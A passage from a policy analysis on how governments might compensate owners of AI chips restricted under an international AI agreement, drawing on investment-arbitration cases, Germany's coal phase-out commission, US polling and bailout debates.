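RWE and Uniper filed claims against the Netherlands in 2021, also under the Energy Charter Treaty. The Dutch government asked German courts to declare the arbitrations inadmissible under EU law, and they did. Uniper had by then agreed to drop its claim as part of Germany's rescue of the company during the 2022 gas crisis. Its case ended in March 2023, according to the case summary *Uniper SE, Uniper Benelux Holding B.V. and Uniper Benelux N.V*, and RWE ended its own after Germany's highest civil court ruled in July 2023. Both companies could then seek compensation only in the Dutch courts, which awarded them nothing. A French company with chips in Germany would probably face the same obstacle to arbitration.

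Westmoreland owned coal mines in Alberta that supplied the plants of three power companies. After deciding to end coal power by 2030, the province agreed in 2016 to pay those companies C$1.36 billion but paid Westmoreland nothing. Westmoreland claimed at least C$470 million from Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). It was going bankrupt at the time, and its creditors took over the mines through a new company. In 2022 a tribunal rejected the new company's claim because it had not owned the mines when Alberta acted. A later claim by the original company also failed.

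Chip lenders could face the same problem. If a shutdown order bankrupts a cloud company and its lenders take over the chips, they may have no treaty claim for a loss that occurred before they owned them. Westmoreland's complaint could also recur, because a state that pays chip owners but not the landlords and electricity suppliers who depend on them would be treating those businesses much as Alberta treated the mines.

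One claim over Germany's coal exit is still open. Azienda Elettrica Ticinese (AET), owned by the Swiss canton of Ticino, brought it over its 15.84% stake in the Lünen coal plant, which must close by 2031. Switzerland is outside the EU, so the objection that ended the Dutch cases does not apply. Germany left the Energy Charter Treaty in December 2023, but Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025) explains that existing investments remain protected for another 20 years.

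Germany filed its latest defence on 18 May 2026. According to Transnational Dispute Management's *Azienda Elettrica Ticinese v Federal Republic of Germany* (2026), Germany argues that AET never checked German law before investing, that Swiss law obliged AET to give up its stake in the plant anyway, and that buyers had offered far less for the shares in 2018 than AET expected. If the tribunal agrees that AET had to sell its shares and that they were worth little, the damages would be small even if Germany broke the treaty. Investor-State Law Guide's *Azienda Elettrica Ticinese v. Federal Republic of Germany* listed the case as pending at the end of June.

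### Which chip owners have a treaty

All of these claims except Westmoreland's relied on the Energy Charter Treaty, which does not cover data centres. Chip owners would need a general investment treaty or a trade agreement with an investment chapter. Whether one applies depends on where the chips are and where the owner is incorporated.

| Owner's country | Location of the chips | Could the owner go to arbitration? |
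|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | No, because the owner is not foreign |
| United States | China | No, the two countries have no investment treaty |
| China | United States | No, for the same reason |
| United States | Germany or Japan | No, unless it owns the chips through another country |
| United States | South Korea | Yes, but South Korea could invoke a strong security exception |
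| China | Netherlands | Yes, and the treaty has no security exception |

The first row covers a large share of the world's AI chips, since US companies own most of them and most are on US soil. The United States and China began negotiating an investment treaty in 2008 but never finished it. Arbitration is therefore a smaller threat to an agreement between those two countries than one might expect from the sums at stake. It matters more for countries that host foreign-owned data centres.

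A company without treaty protection can sometimes gain it by changing its corporate structure. A US company could own its chips in China through a Dutch subsidiary and rely on the treaty between China and the Netherlands. Tribunals accept this if the company does it early enough. Exxon placed a Dutch company above its Venezuelan oil projects in 2005 and 2006, and a tribunal let it claim for the 2007 nationalisation, but not for disputes that existed before the restructuring. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company in 2011, ten months after Australia announced plain packaging for cigarettes. A tribunal dismissed its claim in 2015 as an abuse of the treaty.

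Chip owners who restructure before any government announces consolidation would be in a similar position to Exxon. Some treaties let a state refuse protection to shell companies with no real business in their home country, but many older ones do not. Foreign lenders may have a claim even if the owner has none, because many treaties count loans as investments. United Overseas Bank, one of the lenders to the Indonesian data centre mentioned earlier, could try to claim under a treaty between Singapore and Indonesia.

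Arbitration is slow, even compared with litigation. Many treaties require about six months of negotiation before a claim can start, so the 120 days in the MIRI draft would end first. A case as long as Vattenfall's would last longer than the chips' useful life. At 6% interest, compensation for a $45 million loss would grow to about $78 million by the end of such a case, but a heavily indebted cloud company might not survive the wait.

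Small owners could not afford to bring an arbitration claim. A 2021 study by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law and the law firm Allen & Overy put an investor's average costs at about $6.4 million. That is 14% of a $45 million claim, but nearly ten times the value of 20 chips at $33,000 each.

### Who decides what security requires

A government restricting AI chips would probably rely on a security exception if its treaty has one, and the outcome can depend on the exception's wording. Some exceptions cover any measure that the state "considers necessary" for its essential security. Lawyers call these self-judging, because a tribunal reviews at most whether the state acted in good faith. Others cover measures that are "necessary", and the tribunal decides whether they were.

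The strongest self-judging clauses leave a tribunal almost nothing to decide. A footnote in the trade agreement between the United States and Colombia requires a tribunal to accept the exception once a state invokes it. In *Seda v. Colombia* (2024), the tribunal dismissed on this basis the claims of American investors who had lost a property development that Colombia linked to drug trafficking. The US agreement with South Korea contains the same footnote.

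Clauses that a tribunal reviews have less predictable effects. After Argentina's economic collapse in 2001, two US gas investors challenged its emergency measures under the same treaty. The tribunal in *CMS v. Argentina* found in 2005 that the crisis did not excuse Argentina, but the tribunal in *LG&E v. Argentina* held in 2006 that the crisis excused it for about 17 months.

The Devas cases are closer to chips because they concern technology a state wanted for itself. In 2005 the Indian company Devas agreed to lease capacity on two satellites from the commercial arm of India's space agency. India cancelled the contract in 2011, saying it needed the radio spectrum for defence, the railways and other public uses. Devas's investors in Mauritius and the German company Deutsche Telekom brought separate claims.

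| | Investors in Mauritius | Deutsche Telekom |
|---|---|---|
| Exception covers | Measures "directed to" protecting essential security | Measures "necessary" to protect essential security |
| Decision | It covered the 60% of the spectrum reserved for military needs (2016) | It did not excuse the cancellation (2017) |
| Damages before interest | About $111 million | About $93 million |

The Deutsche Telekom tribunal accepted that India had some military need, but not that meeting this need required cancelling the whole contract. It differed from the tribunal in the Mauritius case partly because the treaties differed, but even the Mauritius treaty's looser clause did not protect the civilian part of India's decision. Suppose a government seizes 1,000 H100s worth $45 million, destroys 600 for safety and gives 400 to its universities. Under the approach in the Mauritius case, it could owe $18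 million for the 400. A government that wants to rely on a security defence should avoid using the same order to help its own AI industry.

If a treaty contains no exceptions, the state can still plead necessity under customary international law. It must show that it faced a grave and imminent peril, had no other way to avert it, and did not help to cause the situation. A government that has spent years subsidising data centres would find the last condition hard to meet. Imminence could also be hard to prove because experts disagree about how close dangerous AI is, although an agreement among many countries would be useful evidence that the state had not invented the danger.

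### Huawei and Nexperia

In 2020 Sweden barred bidders in its 5G auction from using Huawei equipment in the new network and told them to remove it from existing networks by 2025. Huawei filed an ICSID claim in January 2022 under the 1982 treaty between China and Sweden, and UNCTAD records the amount claimed as 5.2 billion kronor, about $569 million. The tribunal held its hearing in late 2024. According to ICSID's *Huawei Technologies Co., Ltd. v. Kingdom of Sweden*, the last written arguments were due in May 2025. UNCTAD still listed the case as pending at the end of August 2026.

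Huawei's claim against Sweden tests whether a state has to pay when it excludes working electronics for security reasons. But Huawei sold the equipment and the Swedish networks owned it, so the case is closer to a claim by Nvidia for lost sales than to one by a cloud company whose chips a state has switched off.

The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and other products, concerns control of a company. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself power to block decisions by Nexperia, which the Chinese company Wingtech owns. It feared that production and know-how would move to China. A week later an Amsterdam court began a separate intervention that removed Wingtech's control of the company. China restricted exports of Nexperia's chips, and carmakers ran short. The government suspended its order in November 2025 but has not revoked it,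 according to Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026).

Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold?* assesses a possible claim under the treaty between China and the Netherlands. The Dutch order could amount to indirect expropriation if it deprived Wingtech of effective control, but the government had not blocked any decision when the analysis appeared, so that claim looked doubtful. A claim of unfair treatment would be easier to argue, though a misuse of Dutch law would have to be blatant to breach the treaty. Because the treaty has no security exception, the Netherlands might have to rely on a defence of necessity.

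In 2026 Wingtech said it would begin arbitration and demand more than $8 billion, according to NL Times' *Chinese owner of Nexperia demands $8 billion from Netherlands over government takeover* (2026). Lawyers cited in Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* think full compensation is unlikely. By mid-November there was no public record of a registered arbitration case. Wingtech is also suing in China under a law against foreign sanctions. The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* reports that Nexperia sued Wingtech in the Netherlands in early November, for $2 billion by Wingtech's account. The Amsterdam court then placed new restrictions on Wingtech, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

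China's export restrictions put pressure on the Dutch government within weeks, while the arbitration had hardly begun a year later. If a country restricts chips owned by a company from a powerful state that hasn't joined an AI agreement, it should therefore worry about retaliation at least as much as about damages.

### Drafting an AI agreement to deal with these claims

The members of an AI agreement could exclude investor claims over measures that carry it out. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement signed in 2016, lets its members exclude claims over tobacco control measures. The AI agreement would have to state that it overrides the members' older investment treaties, including clauses like the one that still protects AET after Germany's withdrawal.

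Most-favoured-nation clauses promise investors treatment no worse than a third country's investors receive. Legal 500's *Sweden's Supreme Court On MFN Clauses* (2026) describes a case in which an investor's own treaty with Georgia offered only a forum he could not use. Sweden's Supreme Court let him use the forum in another country's treaty, because his treaty's most-favoured-nation clause expressly covered dispute settlement. A chip owner whose route to arbitration had been closed could try to use another treaty's forum in the same way.

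An exclusion binds only the agreement's members and their investors. If Indonesia joined and Singapore did not, a Singaporean bank could still bring a claim against Indonesia. Exclusion alone would also leave some owners uncompensated, and they would lobby against the agreement before their governments ratified it.

A waiver given in exchange for payment can bind an owner from any country, because the owner signs it. Germany's nuclear operators gave up their claims in return for payment, and RWE and LEAG did the same in their lignite contract. Suppose the owner of the $45 million cluster has an even chance of winning the full amount in arbitration. After $6.4 million in costs, its claim is worth about $16 million, so it should readily waive the claim for a payment close to fair value. The state avoids its own legal costs and knows immediately how much it must pay.

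The waiver has to cover everyone who could sue. If only the company that runs the Lünen plant had signed one, AET, a minority shareholder, could still have brought its own claim. A chip owner's parent company, foreign shareholders and lenders should sign as well. The waiver should also cover claims in the owner's home courts, because Wingtech filed a lawsuit in China.

The third possibility is a dedicated claims body. In 1981 the United States and Iran ended the hostage crisis partly by moving American companies' lawsuits against Iran from US courts to a new tribunal in The Hague. A $1 billion account of Iranian money paid successful claims, and Iran had to replenish it when it fell below $500 million. The US Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), partly because the companies could take their claims to the tribunal. An AI agreement that closed the US courts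 to chip owners without offering another forum would be harder to defend.

The tribunal took about two decades to resolve the private claims. Paying small owners fixed prices would help a body that handles chip claims avoid such a delay.

| Choice | Owners from member states | Owners from states outside |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude investor claims | Bound, if the agreement overrides older treaties | Not bound |
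| Pay for a waiver | Bound if they sign | Bound if they sign |
| Dedicated claims body | Bound, if it replaces other routes | Bound only if they choose to use it and waive other claims |

None of these choices binds outside states. Singapore's government could still complain to Indonesia under their investment treaty even if a Singaporean bank had signed a waiver, although it would have less reason to once the bank had been paid. The agreement could therefore exclude claims between its members, send owners from member states to the claims body, and offer outside owners the same price if they sign a waiver. A company that refused could still go to arbitration, but it would be giving up prompt payment for a case that might take nine years.

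## Whether the public would accept paying chip owners

A payment that would satisfy every court can still fail because legislators have to vote for the money, and in the United States several of those who most want to restrict AI have promised not to rescue its companies. Public acceptance seems to depend on who decided on the closure, who pays, who receives the money, and whether anyone can explain the sum. When Germany closed its coal plants, it had good answers to the first three questions but explained the sum poorly.

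### Germany's coal commission

In June 2018 the German government asked a commission to plan the end of coal power. Litz, Graichen and Peter (2019) describe its work in *The German Coal Commission*, and Litz knew that work first-hand from advising one of the chairs. The 28 voting members included seven from the mining regions, five from business, five scientists, four from the energy industry, and three each from trade unions and environmental associations. Ministries could attend and speak but could not vote.

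Energy Transition's *German Coal Commission* counts only about ten of the commission's 28 members as opponents of coal. Yet in January 2019, after about 21 hours of final talks according to Clean Energy Wire, the members voted 27 to one to end coal power by 2038. Hannelore Wodtke, who represented a local alliance in the Lausitz mining region, cast the only vote against, pv magazine's *Germany considers closing coal-fired power plants by 2038* (2019) reports.

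Members who did not want to end coal could vote for the plan because it offered something to nearly everyone it would hurt. The table shows what Litz and colleagues expected the plan to cost the federal budget up to 2038.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Aid for mining regions | €40 billion |
| Relief for electricity customers | €16 billion to €32 billion |
| Payments to plant owners | €5 billion to €10 billion |
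| Support for coal workers | €5 billion to €7 billion |
| Cancelling carbon allowances | €3 billion to €4 billion |
| Total | €69 billion to €93 billion |

The plant owners' share was roughly a tenth. The regional aid was at least four times as large, or about €1.2 million for each of the 32,800 direct coal workers. It would pay for transport, digital networks and research, and the government would also move up to 5,000 federal jobs to the regions. Coal workers aged 58 or over could retire early without losing money, and younger ones would get retraining and protection against dismissal. Electricity customers would pay no surcharge for the phase-out, according to Energy Transition's *Germany’s Coal Commission proposes a nebulous 20-year coal-exit pathway* (2019).

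Ending coal was also popular. Energy Transition cites a Spiegel poll in which 73% of Germans found it very important to do so as soon as possible. The owners also had reason to settle, because output from hard-coal plants had fallen by 35% between 2013 and 2018.

The payments to owners still drew criticism. Lawyers disagreed about whether Germany could close the plants without paying, and the Constitutional Court had not ruled on the question. A minimum carbon price would have made the plants less profitable and so reduced the compensation, but only a minority of the commission wanted one.

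The coal commission left the payment amounts to later negotiations and auctions, which caused most of the trouble. The government wrote the lignite payments into law before it had a convincing calculation of the lost profits, so for years critics who thought the companies were getting too much could cite the European Commission's doubts.

One of the commission's chairs called the process a role model in a submission to the New South Wales Parliament. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Coal Commission Final Report* calls the result a minimum consensus that did not resolve the conflict over coal. Both descriptions seem fair. The members agreed to end coal use and compensate owners, but many environmentalists still wanted a much earlier end date.

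### The same conditions for chips

A government could set up a similar commission for chips, with seats for AI companies, lenders, universities, unions and the towns that host data centres. It would have to do so before signing an agreement, because the coal commission needed seven months and the MIRI draft allows only 120 days for consolidation.

Secrecy would be a bigger problem. The coal commission could rely on years of published studies, and anyone can now read its minutes, such as the *Ergebnisprotokoll* (2018), on a freedom-of-information site. Some of the evidence for restricting chips, such as intelligence about another country's AI projects, may be classified. Commission members with security clearance could examine it, but the public would have to trust them. The government could still publish its method for calculating payments, because that depends on chip rents and running costs,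 not on the threat.

Slowing AI is popular in itself. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Public Citizen cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly.

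No published poll appears to cover whether the state should pay chip owners. The nearest evidence, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), is discouraging for them. The 1,000 adults surveyed could choose from seven policies. The most popular, at 39.9%, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for all Americans, which would move money in the opposite direction.

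Concern about jobs helped make the German package acceptable, but it would do less to justify paying chip owners, because data centres employ few people once they are running. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). Many voters might therefore think that restricting chips protects jobs, which would make the restriction easier to defend. But the owners could not present their payment as part of a rescue for a large workforce.

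To be popular, a compensation package might have to include workers AI has already displaced, even though the chip restrictions did not harm them. Around three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio supported guaranteed jobs for people laid off because of AI, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*. One of the two groups behind that poll campaigns for AI regulation, so the wording of the question may have raised support.

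German mining regions wanted aid because they were losing their main employer, but many American towns would be glad to lose a data centre. In the Quinnipiac poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. According to a second-hand count that Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, voters passed about 33 restrictive measures out of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026.

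Consolidation would please some of these towns and anger others. People near a growing facility have a better claim to regional aid than people near an emptied one. Heatmap's *The Case for a Data Center Dividend* (2026) describes a proposal from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that supports data centre construction, for counties to share data centre tax revenue with nearby residents as cash or utility bill credits. A county that lost its data centre would lose tax revenue, and the state could replace part of it for a few years.

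Few people can judge whether hundreds of billions of dollars is a fair price, but a cost per resident is easier to grasp. The US rows below use 72% of the earlier world totals because roughly that share of AI computing capacity is in the United States.

| Payment | Total | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| German lignite companies | Up to €4.35 billion | €52 |
| Whole German coal package | €69 billion to €93 billion | €830 to €1,120 |
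| Moving the smallest US clusters | $0.4 billion | $1 |
| Limiting the use of all US chips | $144 billion | $420 |
| Destroying all US chips | $475 billion | $1,400 |

Germany's whole package cost almost as much per resident as destroying every American AI chip might, although Germany spread the cost over about 20 years. So public acceptance may depend less on the size of the bill than on who receives the money. Most of the German money was for regions and electricity customers, while most of the chip money would go to a few of the world's richest companies. The government could change that by adding a package for other people, but this would raise the bill further.

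### Is compensation a bailout?

The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the AI industry, defines a bailout as government support that prevents a company or industry from collapsing. Its *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the United States has already started one. The examples include direct investment in AI companies, tax credits for data centres, help with foreign sales, and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres. Common Dreams quotes the institute's Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak as saying that such support will protect the companies if private investors pull back.

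Many Democrats agree. In October 2026 Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution against rescuing insolvent AI firms, and Senator Adam Schiff plans a similar one in the Senate, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). The House resolution would not be binding. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so the resolution's supporters will soon have more influence.

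Casar also introduced a House bill to pause advanced AI development, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The legislators most willing to restrict chips may therefore be especially reluctant to compensate their owners.

If the AI market crashed, an owner with a fair compensation claim would receive less, because the chips would have earned less, whereas a company seeking a bailout would need more. The House resolution's reasoning leaves room for this distinction. According to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself*, the resolution opposes extra money for firms that face collapse because of stress in the AI market. Owners ordered to switch off their chips would lose money for a different reason.

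However, a badly designed scheme could become a bailout. For instance, a lump sum fixed before a crash would overpay the owners. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the law professor Cheryl Block's term "covert bailout" for aid whose form hides its purpose and beneficiaries. Critics could fairly apply the term to a government purchase of chips at pre-crash prices after the market had fallen.

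Such a fall may have nothing to do with an agreement. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion of market value within days in November 2026 after its chief executive resigned over a scandal, according to Lau and colleagues. If chip rents collapsed for an unrelated reason before the state took the chips, the law should base compensation on the lower rents, even though it otherwise uses prices from before the first announcement.

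### Companies that asked for a slower pace

Several AI companies endorsed pacing AI development in July 2026 and again in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September urging a slower pace. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump replied by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

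A voter could reasonably ask why the state should pay companies for a restriction they requested. But a company can support a rule that binds all its competitors and still object to bearing an unusually large part of the cost. A company that agrees to a slower pace also hasn't agreed to give up its chips. Germany's nuclear operators accepted a phase-out deal around 2000, and the Constitutional Court later protected the electricity production the deal had promised them.

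The four leaders also do not speak for most of the largest chip owners. Google, which owns DeepMind, is a major exception, but none of the four comes from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle. OpenAI rents nearly all the chips it uses, and Anthropic's views do not bind the cloud companies that supply it or those companies' lenders.

The statements matter more for chips bought afterward. A company that has publicly asked for limits can hardly claim that limits surprised it, and courts in the Netherlands and the United States consider what an owner could expect. A government could also cite the statements in negotiations when asking these companies to accept less than full value, or to take part of their payment as permitted computing time.

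### Arguments for and against paying

The practical argument for paying chip owners is that they would cooperate. They know where their chips are, who has lent money against them and which ones they have resold, and they have less reason to hide this if they are paid. But owners of large data centres cannot hide them, so this argument mainly supports paying small owners.

Large owners have a stronger claim based on respect for property. They bought their chips legally, and everyone would benefit from a safer world, so it seems unfair to make a few companies bear the whole cost. Opponents can answer that a business should pay to end a danger it creates, as a polluter has to pay for its own filters. That answer works best against a company training the most dangerous models, and is much weaker against a data centre whose customers use the same kind of chip to forecast the weather or design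 medicines.

Payment might also reduce political resistance. Super PACs (US campaign groups that can spend without limit) with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $55 million on the 2026 elections, according to Common Dreams. But companies could take the payment and keep lobbying for more. About three-quarters of voters in the three-state poll said that money from AI super PACs would make them less likely to support a candidate, so a politician might gain more votes by refusing to pay the companies.

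Opponents of payment also say that the owners knew the risk. AI executives have warned about dangerous AI for years, and the price of a chip should already reflect the chance of regulation. The owners have a good reply, based on AI Now's list of federal support, that the government encouraged them to build while it knew about the same risk. Germany had to compensate nuclear operators for investments that its law had encouraged. Taxpayers could also use the list to argue for paying less, since the state could deduct subsidies it had already given for the same equipment.

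The objection that payment encourages more building is harder to answer. Suppose a company can spend $35 million on chips that would earn $42 million after running costs, but thinks there is a 40% chance that the state will destroy them before they earn anything. All amounts are present values.

| Payment if the state destroys the chips | Expected return | Does the company buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $25.2 million | No |
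| Half the purchase price | $32.2 million | No |
| The full purchase price | $39.2 million | Yes |
| The chips' full value | $42 million | Yes |

A company promised full value has no reason to consider the risk. A cut-off date restores that reason only if late buyers receive less than they paid. Under the earlier proposal to refund late purchases in full, the company in this example would still buy.

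A government could refund small late buyers in full, because they can hide their chips, and refund large data centres only in part. The law may limit partial refunds, since officials who physically take chips in the United States probably owe their market value. The policy would be easier to defend if the government announced it before people bought the chips.

### Universities and start-ups

A university with 20 H100s would exceed the MIRI draft's threshold, but it has little in common with Google, and paying it would be cheap and probably uncontroversial. If a government paid full value for only the first 1,000 H100-equivalents that each owner lost, no owner could receive more than about $33 million. The limit would have to apply to a whole corporate group, or large companies would divide their chips among subsidiaries.

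Universities may need computing time more than money. A researcher halfway through a project can't do much with a cheque if nobody is allowed to sell new chips. A place in a monitored data centre would let the work continue, and the state would not have to pay twice for chips bought with a public grant. It could give priority to students and to researchers with fixed deadlines.

The case for generosity to start-ups is less obvious. Some have wealthy investors who knowingly took a risk, while pension savers own part of the large companies. Many start-ups rent their chips, so a scheme based on ownership would pay the chips' owners instead. A temporary right to buy computing time at a regulated price would help both start-ups that own chips and those that rent them, and it would cost less than valuing each firm's lost prospects.

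### Countries with few chips

Taxpayers across Germany helped pay for the mining regions, with which they shared a government and a federal budget. Kenyan taxpayers share no such budget with the owners of a data centre in Virginia. Suppose a country contributes 1% of a $100 billion fund but hosts only 0.1% of the chips. It pays $1 billion, its chip owners receive $100 million, and the other $900 million goes abroad.

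A country with no chips could say that it neither created the danger nor earned much from AI. Countries with many chips could answer that the country would also be safer and shouldn't get that benefit for free. But it may already be giving up the valuable chance to build its own AI industry. Under a formula based on residual value, it gets nothing for that, because it has no chips to lose.

Regional aid is the better model here. Germany paid mining regions for prospects they were about to lose, even though the regions did not own the power plants. Plan A's inducements would do something similar for countries that join later. Those countries would need some assurance that the United States and China would keep the promise once the chips were under control.

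The countries asked to contribute would also want a say in the terms. The coal commission gave a quarter of its votes to people from the mining regions, and the Multilateral Fund for ozone gave developing countries and donors the same number of seats. If the United States and China set the price of chips alone, other governments could reasonably refuse to contribute.
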